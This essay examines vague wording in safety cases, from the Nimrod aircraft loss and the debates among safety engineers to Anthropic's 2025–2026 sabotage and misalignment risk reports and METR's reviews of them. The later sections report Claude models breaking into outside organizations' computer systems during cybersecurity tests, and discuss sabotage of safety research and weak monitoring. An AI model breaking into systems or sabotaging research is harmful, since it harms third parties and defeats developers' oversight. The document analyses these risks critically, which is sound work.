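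An unsigned web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, argues that Haddon-Cave started the story too late. It traces the decline of the airworthiness system to an RAF supply policy of 1987 and accuses him of ignoring audits that showed this. On this account, Baber should have inherited an up-to-date safety case but had to commission one from scratch, so he did more to meet his legal obligations than his predecessors had. Haddon-Cave, by contrast, dates the requirement for a safety case to 2002. The page lists the kinds of evidence it relies on but attaches only the 1998 report, so its charge against Haddon-Cave is hard to assess. If the page is right, more of the blame belongs to people who had left before 2001. That would not change what happened at the handover meetings, but it would mean that the safety case was even more overdue.

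### Explaining away a finished design

Lord Cullen had described similar problems on the railways in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod safety case began. He was investigating the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in west London, which killed 31 people. He warned of "an existing tendency for safety cases to become bureaucratic", according to Haddon-Cave, and found that companies wrote them mainly to comply with the regulations. A railway inspector told Cullen's inquiry that safety cases written by outside consultants were "completely ineffective". Major Holden, a former inspector, testified that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. QinetiQ's failure was worse than those Holden described, because it did not even read the Nimrod reports.

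Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, discussed timing in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?* If engineers write a thorough safety case after the design is final, they may discover a problem that calls for an expensive redesign or limits on how people use the system. Managers who will accept neither can ask for what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case". The Military Aviation Authority gives the typical argument in such a case as "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..."

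An argument written to excuse a missed requirement can still be sound. If the oil company's valve takes fourteen seconds to close instead of the required ten, a calculation might show that the extra gas would disperse harmlessly. Reviewers should be suspicious because the company looked for that calculation only after the valve had missed the limit, but they can still check it. If the company had promised only that the valve would close "promptly enough", it would not have needed to justify the extra four seconds, so vague wording can hide the fact that a company has changed its standard to suit a finished design.

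The Nimrod safety case does not quite match Kelly's description, because an author has to recognize a defect to apologise for it, and BAE had left H73 unassessed. It is closer to another trap on Kelly's list, in which a diagram contains the claim "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites a hazard log as proof, but the entries in the log are much less settled.

### Deciding first, overconfidence and concealment

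A safety case can state a confident conclusion based on unfinished work for three different reasons, and the document can be the same in each case. Managers may have decided to go ahead whatever the safety case found. They may sincerely believe the system is safe, and so see little reason to examine it closely. Or somebody may know about a problem and hide it.

The RAF's decision to keep the Nimrod flying can't fully explain why H73 was overlooked. The RAF needed the aircraft in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the replacement was so late that XV230 was still in service when it would probably otherwise have been scrapped. But after the crash the ministry switched off the hot-air system, and by December 2007 it had also suspended air-to-air refuelling, while the fleet kept flying. Similar restrictions in 2004 would have made the Nimrod less useful on long missions, but they would not have grounded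 it. No published finding shows that anyone ordered the people writing the safety case to reach a favourable answer.

Overconfidence explains more, because people who believed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" would not have expected to find anything serious and would have seen little harm in skipping the reports. Baber's evidence fits this, although he gave it after 14 people had died and had an obvious interest in presenting the failure as an honest mistake. Haddon-Cave's judgement carries more weight because he spent two years on the inquiry and criticized Baber severely. He rejected the coroner's remark about a "cavalier approach to safety" and attributed the fundamental problems to structure, culture and procedure, "not indifference". But the project team was under heavy pressure, and overwork would explain unread reports too.

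Only the finding against BAE amounts to concealment, because BAE hid how much work it had left undone. But Haddon-Cave did not conclude that its managers knew the duct was likely to start a fire, and they could hardly have known the true risk of a hazard they had not properly assessed. They may also have been overconfident. Someone who is sure that an aircraft is safe can regard gaps in its paperwork as harmless, and so find it easier to hide them.

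A requirement for precise wording would have done little about the overconfidence, but it might have exposed the concealment. If BAE had had to state how many hazards were still open, it could not have relied on a general impression that the task was complete. It might have lied instead, as many students did in the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues when they could not be vague. But the project team could have checked BAE's number against the reports it already had, whereas the students who received those lies could not check what they were told before they acted.

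## Do safety-case regimes themselves encourage vague claims?

Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that his Review, after the loss of the Nimrod, recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases" to counter a culture of "paper safety". Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has a more basic objection. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe, and she thinks that asking for such an argument creates the problem. Engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and reviewers then examine their argument instead of asking how the system could cause harm. This process produces a persuasive document but may not make the system any safer.

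Most of Leveson's argument concerns bias, which a precise claim doesn't prevent. For example, the Nimrod safety case gave an exact leak rate for fuel couplings that was badly wrong. Her argument is relevant to vague wording when the regime sets the conclusion before authors have analysed anything, and when reviewers check the support for a claim without asking what would refute it.

### A conclusion chosen in advance

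Some safety-case practitioners accept that official definitions encourage a favourable conclusion. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the SCSC, a British network of safety engineers, compares several definitions. The Military Aviation Authority asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that an air system is safe", and the Civil Aviation Authority wants to see that a facility or organization is "adequately safe". The Office for Nuclear Regulation instead asks for a description of the hazards and the reasonably practicable measures against them. Its definition doesn't require the author to state that the plant is safe.

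The SCSC is concerned that the positive definitions produce biased arguments. The definitions could also produce vague claims. A definition that has to cover every military aircraft can't include a maximum rate of fuel fires, so it needs a general word such as "safe". If an author copies that word into the top-level claim, the claim is vague before the analysis begins. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) gives "the system is acceptably safe" as the typical conclusion, and this copying may be part of the reason. But the definitions don't stop anyone from adding a rate, and the Military Aviation Authority's own manual tells authors to define "acceptably safe".

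It is also unclear whether prescriptive rules, the alternative to safety cases, are more precise. Leveson points out that it is hard to produce evidence that something is safe. Wilkinson replies, in a paper that borrows her title, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that prescriptive rules have the same difficulty, because they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe.

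For example, the industry's guidelines for airliner software, DO-178C, set 71 objectives for the most critical software, and a developer can state precisely that it has met them all. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the guidelines don't explain why meeting these objectives is enough. He assumes that the committee behind the guidelines had an argument in mind and never wrote it down. Under such a regime, developers make a precise claim about compliance but leave the claim about safety unstated, so nobody can object to its wording.

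Experience had largely supported the unstated claim. Rushby wrote in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software. They had traced some to faulty requirements, where the software met its specification but the specification was wrong. A developer could have met all 71 DO-178C objectives in those cases, because the standard takes the system's requirements as given.

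Leveson's remedy, quoted by the SCSC, is for certification to concentrate on trying to show that a system is unsafe. The SCSC replies that this would replace one bias with another, and proposes a single case that covers both the safe and unsafe characteristics of a system. Neither proposal requires anyone to define "safe". But an engineer trying to prove that a valve is unsafe has to decide how slow a response is too slow, and so will notice that a claim is vague sooner than a colleague collecting favourable test results.

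### Is "confirmation bias" the right name?

Peter Ladkin, who teaches logic and works with safety assessors at the University of Bielefeld, doubts the diagnosis. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) uses "confirmation bias" narrowly, to mean that someone acts on a belief, has experiences that fit it, and believes it more strongly for that reason alone. His example is a vicar who often cycles downhill on poor brakes towards a quiet main street where few drivers keep to the speed limit. No car has ever been in the way, and each safe arrival makes the habit seem more reasonable.

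This definition of confirmation bias may cover the people who flew the Nimrod for 30 years and thought it "safe anyway", but not an engineer who searches the files for favourable test results. Most writers on safety cases, including the SCSC, also use the term for that kind of one-sided search, so this part of the disagreement is mainly about what the term means.

White (2014), another contributor to the exchange, had written several safety cases. White agreed that an author starts out intending to argue that the system is safe, but added that "you can only make a claim that the evidence supports". This constrains an author who gives a valve's closing time in seconds far more than one who writes that it closes "promptly". White's reply therefore depends on authors defining and defending "acceptable" along the way, as White expected them to.

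### Twenty problems that six safety cases missed

BlackBerry QNX's experience gives some idea of what a one-sided search can miss. The company makes an operating system that it certifies for use in cars and other safety-critical products. It prepared safety cases for the system in 2010 and in every year from 2012 to 2016, and all six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company asked its engineers to argue that the product was unsafe and then tried to eliminate each argument. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) reports that the engineers found more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed. The company could not fix some of them immediately, so it sent the certification body 13 requests for temporary concessions, each with a plan to fix the problem.

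In one example, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic check whenever they submitted code for review. In earlier years, they were asked whether they followed this process. They said yes, and a random audit appeared to confirm this. In 2018, they were instead asked whether they could think of a time when they had not followed it. Some then said that they did not always publish new results when they resubmitted code after a reviewer sent it back for changes. This had worried them for some time, but they had not had a suitable occasion to mention it.

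Hobbs presents this as a cure for bias, but the change also made the claim more precise. "We follow the process" can mean "always" or "nearly always", so a programmer who knew of a few exceptions could honestly agree with it. Under the new question, a single exception counted as a counterexample. The one-sided search and the loose wording had reinforced each other, since the authors were hoping for a yes and had asked a question that almost everyone could answer that way.

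*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that, like the original question, make people more confident without giving them good grounds for it. Invented figures show how a vague question can do this. Suppose there is an even chance that programmers sometimes skip the check. If they never skip it, they will certainly say that they follow the process, and if they sometimes skip it, they will still say so 95 per cent of the time. A yes should then raise an assessor's confidence that they never skip it only from 50 to 51 per cent, because 1/(1 + 0.95) is about 0.51. An assessor who feels 90 per cent sure after that answer is showing probative blindness. Now suppose the assessor asks for an exception instead, and programmers who sometimes skip the check fail to think of one only 30 per cent of the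 time. If they offer none, confidence should rise from 50 to 77 per cent, because 1/(1 + 0.3) is about 0.77.

Rae and Alexander drew their instances from the history of accidents. These instances show that the phenomenon exists, but not how common it is or whether safety cases cause more of it than checklists do. The QNX figures are also limited because they come from a company employee and cover one product, with no comparison group. A seventh examination might have found some of the problems however the engineers had framed their questions. Hobbs himself says that ordinary audits could have found the examples he describes.

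QNX's earlier practice gives more direct evidence that a regime can influence what a company writes. Before 2018, the company prepared each argument twice. It used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which lays out claims and evidence as a diagram, for auditors, and a network of probabilities, which could express doubt, for its own safety engineers. A GSN diagram might cite records of a training course as evidence that programmers were competent. The network could also account for the course being two years old and having focused on a different programming language. According to Hobbs, auditors received the version with less room for doubt because they expected that format.

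*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports an experiment on whether the choice of notation affects how people structure a safety argument. Hobbs later cited it as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. The experiment did not examine how the arguments' conclusions were worded.

### Can reviewers correct the bias?

Wilkinson accepts Leveson's concern about bias. He says this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes rely so heavily on a regulator that rigorously challenges each safety case, and he thinks she pays too little attention to the regulator's role. Rushby agrees that motivated outsiders are good at finding faults in other people's arguments. But he notes that committees scrutinize industry standards intensely, and that a safety case for a single system may get less scrutiny.

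HSE's record partly supports Wilkinson. Its inspectors can refuse a safety case, but its 2007 audit still found many standards too generic to measure. Rigorous challenge is part of the regime, but the regulator has to fund and maintain it.

Ladkin describes what may happen when a reviewer lacks the expertise to assess a safety case. The argument runs to hundreds of pages, the reviewer can't follow half of the mathematics, and believing the conclusion that "this system is acceptably safe in operation" becomes close to an act of faith. But he doesn't think this is peculiar to safety cases. Civil aviation assessors also read long arguments with supporting evidence, whether or not anyone calls the documents a safety case, so any psychological weakness should affect them and safety-case reviewers equally. He also knew companies that submitted the same arguments for the same equipment under both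 regimes.

On Ladkin's reading, Leveson has to show that people wrongly conclude that a system is "acceptably safe" more often in a safety-case regime than in one where developers apply specified precautions and tick them off. He saw no sign of this among the half-dozen to a dozen assessors he worked with. This is weak evidence, since he knew and admired them and bias is hard to spot in colleagues. But he is right that faults common to both regimes don't count against safety cases in particular. Leveson makes a similar point in the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, where she lists late starts and a focus on compliance among the reasons that safety efforts in general waste money.

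Ladkin blames vague rules instead. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, lets a company reuse old software that is "proven in use". In his summary, the company needs "adequate documentation" that dangerous faults are unlikely, and the new setting has to be "sufficiently close" to the old one. Most people don't know what either phrase requires, and when they find out, they protest that nobody has that kind of material. Assessors then come under pressure to accept less than they should. Ladkin also describes suppliers whose arguments are rejected for reasons they don't understand. He and his colleagues had spent nearly four years working out what evidence would be adequate.

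This is only one expert's account, but it is more direct evidence about vagueness than anything in the argument over bias. If a standard asks for "adequate documentation", a company that claims to have adequate documentation is repeating the standard's wording. The vagueness would then come from the standard, with or without a safety case.

### The dispute over accident rates

Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases and goal-based rules, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her claim. He had reasons to defend the regime, because he helped develop it at HSE in the 1990s and later designed Australia's offshore safety regulator. The HSE figures he cites start only in the late 1990s, several years after the regime was introduced, so they can't show whether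 it reduced accidents. He concedes that such effects are hard to measure because major accidents are rare, many other things affect them, and figures for everyday injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

Leveson also thought the companies being certified had often led the push for goal-based rules in the United States. If so, they may have wanted, among other things, the freedom over wording that such rules give them. Wilkinson says Britain adopted goal-based rules because Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that prescription alone was not enough. Wilkinson also says companies found the new duties neither cheap nor easy. Both accounts could be true of their own countries, and a regime that an inquiry recommends for good reasons can still leave room for vague claims.

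Wilkinson's best evidence for safety cases concerns the process of preparing them much more than the conclusions they reach. He quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that the British regulations had improved how companies identify and control hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought about their operations so systematically. Others doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review collected perceived benefits rather than accident data, but it suggests that engineers can learn a lot from preparing a safety case even if its top-level claim is vague.

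Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about American nuclear submarines, which Leveson used as a comparison. Wilkinson points out that one organization runs a fleet with only a few classes of vessel, so it can prescribe in detail, whereas nearly every oil platform is different. That variety would also push regulators towards general wording. So even if claims were vaguer for oil platforms than for submarines, the comparison couldn't show whether the safety-case regime or the variety of equipment was responsible.

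### The same equipment under two regimes

Researchers have measured very little of this. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) comes from the University of York, where much of the modern method originated, and says there is poor evidence that safety cases are worth their cost. It rejects some criticisms, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but considers the risk of confirmation bias credible. The main earlier investigation, published by NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners.

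Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare three ways of justifying it: a safety case in GSN, a table of hazards showing that every risk is low or tolerable, and the standard DO-178C documents. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well engineers understood how software failures could contribute to hazards. They would also count the safety events the software caused over five years of operation. Habli and colleagues expect a clearer argument to make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system but to reduce these events for software that steers an unmanned aircraft on the ground. They doubt that companies would pay for the study, because justifying even one system is expensive and managers are unlikely to approve doing it twice.

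That study would test whether safety cases work, but not how vaguely their conclusions are worded. A cheaper study could measure vagueness using existing documents. Researchers would collect pairs of documents about the same equipment, one from a safety-case regime and one from a prescriptive regime, and remove anything that identified the regime. Several engineers would then independently decide which items on a list of possible findings would make each top-level claim false. More disagreement among the engineers would indicate a vaguer claim.

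| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Engineers disagree more about the safety-case claims | The regime encourages vague claims |
| They disagree equally about both | The cause lies elsewhere, such as in the law or in real uncertainty |
| The prescriptive documents claim only compliance | Prescription avoids the question of safety instead of answering it precisely |

A small sample would be enough if the effect were large. If the regime made no difference, each pair would be equally likely to lean either way, and in a sample of ten pairs, nine or more would lean the same way only about 2 per cent of the time. Identical wording in both documents would be harder to interpret, because the companies Ladkin knew may have reused their arguments to save work. One regime could then have shaped the documents for both.

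Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. Researchers would struggle to get the documents because companies and regulators usually keep safety cases confidential, as Steinzor complained. They could instead run an experiment in which they give engineers the same test results for a valve, ask some to show that it is safe and others to describe its risks, and compare their conclusions. This would isolate the effect of the instruction, but the volunteers would have no production schedule to meet or inspector to satisfy.

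## How do frontier AI developers word their safety conclusions?

Companies and regulators usually keep safety cases confidential, but the developers of the most capable AI models publish many of their safety conclusions, so anyone can check what the wording rules out. Developers reach these conclusions under frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. A framework may set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. A safety determination is the company's stated conclusion about a model's risk, such as "very low" or "below the threshold".

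Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the longest series of determinations about misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. It has used almost the same few words throughout, so readers can see how much the meaning of those words changed.

### From "very low" to "low"

The series began with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by distorting the results of safety research that people relied on. It concluded that this "sabotage risk" was "very low, but not fully negligible".

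In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". Later that month, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, repeated that rating and added three others. It rated the risk from AI that automates research and development "very low", without qualification. The rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible", and the rating for novel types was "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

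In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model released only to selected customers, as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In August, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

These ratings look like readings from one instrument, but Anthropic changed what it was rating:

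| Report | Harm it considered | Innocent mistakes by the model | Routes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Catastrophic outcomes | Included | Eight |
| April 2026 | "Significantly harmful" outcomes | Excluded | Six |
| August 2026 | Catastrophic harm | Excluded | Eight |

In April, Anthropic left out sabotage inside other AI companies and governments because few outsiders could use Mythos Preview. That reason is sensible, and the company openly listed the remaining routes. But a reader who compared only the ratings would not know that the April one covered fewer routes and left out honest errors. The April rating was also the first in which Anthropic acknowledged an increase, so the change in scope did not simply make the company look better.

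Anthropic's use of "low" also changed. In its February summary, it wrote that risks were "low for each of our priority threat models", including those it had just rated "very low". Six months later, "low" meant one level above "very low".

### How low is "very low"?

Anthropic attached no probability to any of these ratings in its summaries. It came closest to defining the first two when it said the models did not pose "a significant risk". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' safety arguments, quoted that phrase in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) to explain what "very low but not negligible" meant. The explanation is still vague, because "significant" needs a definition as much as "very low" does.

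Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who went through all 186 pages of the August report, didn't think there was a strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium" either. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the conclusion was therefore bound to be "kind of vibey".

In February and April, Anthropic gave priority to cases in which a model could cause a "very large increase" in the likelihood of a major catastrophe. A footnote gave the example of a proportional increase of 50 per cent or more. This is a relative figure without a baseline. A 50 per cent increase would raise a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe to 1.5 per cent, but it would raise a 10 per cent chance to 15 per cent, adding ten times as much risk.

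The ratings also cover both the risk that Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. In April Anthropic stated that "very low, but higher than for previous models" described both. If, to use invented figures, each of ten developers independently posed a 0.1 per cent risk, together they would pose a risk of about 1 per cent. Someone could reasonably call 0.1 per cent "very low" but not 1 per cent, and readers can't tell whether Anthropic would make that distinction.

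By August the company had a much more formal argument. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divided the main risk into misalignment that it knew about, unknown misalignment that would appear across most situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each type, the risk is

p × h × u,

where p is the probability that the misalignment exists, h is the harm to expect if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that the company's safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is the sum of the three products.

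The structure is sound, but its inputs are words rather than numbers. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes severe and pervasive unknown misalignment as "very unlikely" and the harm from pervasive misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 5 per cent probability with half of the harm getting through, which makes p × u 2.5 per cent. Another might assume 0.1 per cent with a quarter getting through, which makes it 0.025 per cent. Both readers could agree with every sentence even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

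More precise claims appear further down. For example, Anthropic argues that its training tasks are too narrow to teach a model to seek power. It said in both February and April that it knew of no crisp definition of "narrow", so it had a Claude model score every training environment out of 100 for features that might reward power-seeking. In April the scoring failed for 0.3 per cent of environments, and none of the others scored above 18. Staff checked the failed cases by hand and reviewed every environment that scored above 5. Anyone with access could repeat this exercise and get a different answer, whereas a rating of "very low" can't be checked this way. The scores support Anthropic's conclusion, but it did not say what score would have changed its rating.

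### Which observation would change the rating?

If a model's sabotage contributed to a catastrophe, Anthropic could still point out that it had called the risk "not negligible". This is the same defence as "acceptable never meant zero risk" in the aircraft example. Inspectors can count fires across a fleet of aircraft and compare them with a stated rate, but nobody can count catastrophes this way, so a claim about catastrophe risk has to be tested against warning signs that the company names beforehand.

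The April update has a one-paragraph section headed "Observations that could change our risk assessment". In it, Anthropic says that alignment depends heavily on the details of training and that it will probably redo the analysis for new training runs. It also says that "many findings" could make key parts of the assessment inapplicable to a later model, but it doesn't name any.

The second half of the April rating, "higher than for previous models," is easier to test, because it would be false if Opus 4.6 turned out to have been riskier than Mythos Preview. Comparisons like this are also more believable than absolute ratings, as the example of the seller with two goods showed, and this one was unfavorable to the newer product. Anthropic explained that Mythos Preview appeared to be the best-aligned model it had released, but that the overall risk had gone up because the model was much more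 capable and staff let it work with much less supervision.

A serious incident then tested how evidence affects the ratings. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the open internet. Staff found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and in August they found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of 481 million transcripts that found no other case as severe.

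The fourth case, a break-in in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. About a month later, still unaware of the break-in, Anthropic rated the model's sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". In the February report, it reasoned that it would probably have seen warning signs if its earlier models had been pursuing misaligned goals. The break-in shows that a serious event could stay in the company's records unnoticed for seven months. It doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 had misaligned goals, since the model had been told to attack what it thought was a simulated target. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

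The wording of February's rating lets people argue either way about whether the break-in made it false. Critics could say that a model with a "very low" risk of sabotage does not break into strangers' computers. Anthropic could reply that the rating covered only contributions to catastrophe, and that nothing catastrophic followed.

### Why did the rating rise if the argument still held?

Anthropic cited the cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating to "low" in August. But it also wrote, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". It chose "low" out of caution because it had become less certain.

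This can be consistent. A rating has to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong. Suppose the risk is 0.01 per cent if the argument is sound and 2 per cent if it is not. A company that is 99 per cent sure of its argument should put the overall risk at about 0.03 per cent, because 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 2 is roughly 0.03. If an unpleasant surprise reduces its confidence to 90 per cent, the overall risk becomes about 0.21 per cent, seven times as high, although no step of the argument has changed. (These figures are invented. Anthropic published none.)

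On this reading, the August rating was a reasonable response to the incidents and perhaps deserves credit, because the company could have defended leaving the rating alone. But in February, Anthropic had rated the risk from novel weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which separated the level of risk from its confidence in that level. In August it made its uncertainty about misalignment part of the level itself. A reader who sees "low" can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the danger has grown, which would call for better safeguards, or only that it knows less about the danger, which would call for better measurement.

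One of the eight claims in the August argument is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as a hidden flaw that an insider trains into a model, is "low". Mowshowitz pointed out a simpler problem, which is that the total risk from misalignment can't be smaller than one of its parts, so it couldn't be "very low". He would have been inclined to say "medium". He also noticed that the August report retroactively changed one of February's ratings from "very low" to "low". The correction is to the company's credit, but without a scale it is hard to know what the change means.

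### Right answer, inadequate argument

METR has reviewed these reports several times, and it has tended to accept Anthropic's rating while rejecting much of the argument for it.

In May 2026, METR published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. That section covers the risk that AI could do research so well that technology advances faster than people can control it. Anthropic had rated the risk of a catastrophe from this as "very low", based partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". It had focused on whether AI could fully automate research, although AI might speed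 up research to a dangerous degree well before then.

Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with "very low". It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In Hawkins's terms, METR undercut the argument but did not rebut the claim. METR could check this claim independently because it was close to something observable, in that somebody would probably notice if a model were running a whole field of research by itself.

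The October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the new misalignment rating. The METR reviewers thought on balance that "low" was right, but for different reasons from Anthropic's. Anthropic cited limits on what its models could do covertly, evidence about their alignment, and its own ability to catch misbehaviour. The reviewers relied mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards. They judged the report far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring looked worse than the published evidence suggested.

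The reasons matter because they determine how long the rating will last. A risk that is low because the safeguards work may stay low when a better model arrives, but one that is low because the models aren't yet capable of much harm will rise as they improve, and they are improving quickly. Stating how long the claim would hold, like the twelve months in the fuel-fire example, would have required Anthropic to say which it expected. With only the word "low", the company and its reviewers could agree on the rating while disagreeing about why it was true, much as the engineer, the manager and the lawyer could all sign "acceptably safe".

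The terms of the review limit how far readers can rely on it. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, though it did neither, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments. They described the review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR's reviews can also change the document under review. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed one version of the sabotage report dated 11 February and another received on 3 March, and it expected the public text to change to match the second.

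### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's framework contains at least one numerical threshold. The company treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, from its pace before AI began to help, as an early warning that automated research may be becoming hard to control. In the public version of its August report, it acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

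Unlike "very low", this claim can be tested, because a speed-up of 2 or more would make it false. But Anthropic did not say publicly how close to 2 its estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

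The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little unless the measurement is very accurate. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, an invented but modest figure for something this hard to measure, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a 44 per cent chance that the true value was above 2. That chance would be somewhat lower if, as Anthropic believes, its estimate was too high.

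METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. It also says it is plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

Anthropic made its public sentence more definite than its private one by leaving out the doubt, so the fault here was not vagueness. An outsider with access could catch this only because the threshold was a number. If Anthropic had promised to act when AI made its research "substantially faster", there would have been no figure of 1.97 to compare with a threshold.

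The company has not said publicly why it omitted the doubt, but it did explain its redactions from a related study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a believable reason to withhold research results, but a poor one for leaving out an admission that the speed-up might already exceed 2, since a competitor would learn very little from it. Staff may simply have thought they should publish their best estimate.

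### The pressure to find that a model is below the line

Anthropic's earlier Responsible Scaling Policy would have required the company to show that it had reduced the risks from misalignment "to acceptable levels" if a model passed a certain threshold. It also committed the company to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's unilateral commitments of this kind.

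Holden Karnofsky, one of the four people who wrote the pilot sabotage report, gave a first-hand account that month of how the old policy had worked. He reported pressure to find that models had not crossed thresholds that would force a pause, but said nobody had made an unreasonable call as a result.

Karnofsky's statement that there was pressure deserves more weight than his assurance that all the calls were reasonable. He had no obvious reason to invent the pressure, since it reflects badly on the company's earlier determinations, although it did help him argue for changing the policy. Any company would like to give that assurance, and he was not a neutral judge of it. Both statements could easily be true, because a reasonable person can often place a model on either side of a loosely worded threshold, so pressure can decide the outcome without anybody making an indefensible judgement.

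Anthropic's documents partly support him. The company had promised to write sabotage reports for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the relevant threshold. The Opus 4.6 report quotes a passage saying the purpose was "not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments of model capabilities". Anthropic had evidently found the threshold hard to apply and preferred to write the extra reports rather than decide whether each model had crossed it.

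Karnofsky's remedy was a report that need not reach a set verdict. A developer that must prove that risk is acceptable in order to continue will look for an argument that reaches that conclusion, which is also Leveson's complaint about safety cases. If it only has to describe the risk, it can say that the risk is higher than last time. Bowman and colleagues, including Karnofsky, had already chosen the name "risk report" because they wanted to describe the existing level of risk and thought "safety case" might imply that they were arguing for a predetermined level.

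The later reports fit this theory fairly well. Anthropic admitted an increase in April and raised its rating in August, though it said it could have argued for keeping the rating unchanged. We can't know whether it would have done the same if a pause had been at stake.

Critics object that the change removed the consequence along with the pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate, which includes the abandoned commitments to slow or stop. Another complaint was about the wording of a letter to Congress. Calvin said the letter described the break-ins as best understood as a result of the faulty test set-up, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and that Anthropic later withdrew from this position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company could have handled some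 of these matters better, including the letter. He defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly things Anthropic had done for safety, such as delaying the release of Mythos.

In his review of the August report, Mowshowitz argues for fixed thresholds because commitments are meant for the times when a company would rather not keep them. He expects Anthropic and its competitors to redefine or otherwise get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act when a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold, so he takes the documents seriously but not literally. Anthropic reworded two thresholds in that report. Mowshowitz found the new automated research threshold harder to follow but acceptable, and he worried that the one for novel biological weapons was too narrow. He accepts that a company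 must be able to relax its rules on good evidence, because otherwise it would not make them strict in the first place.

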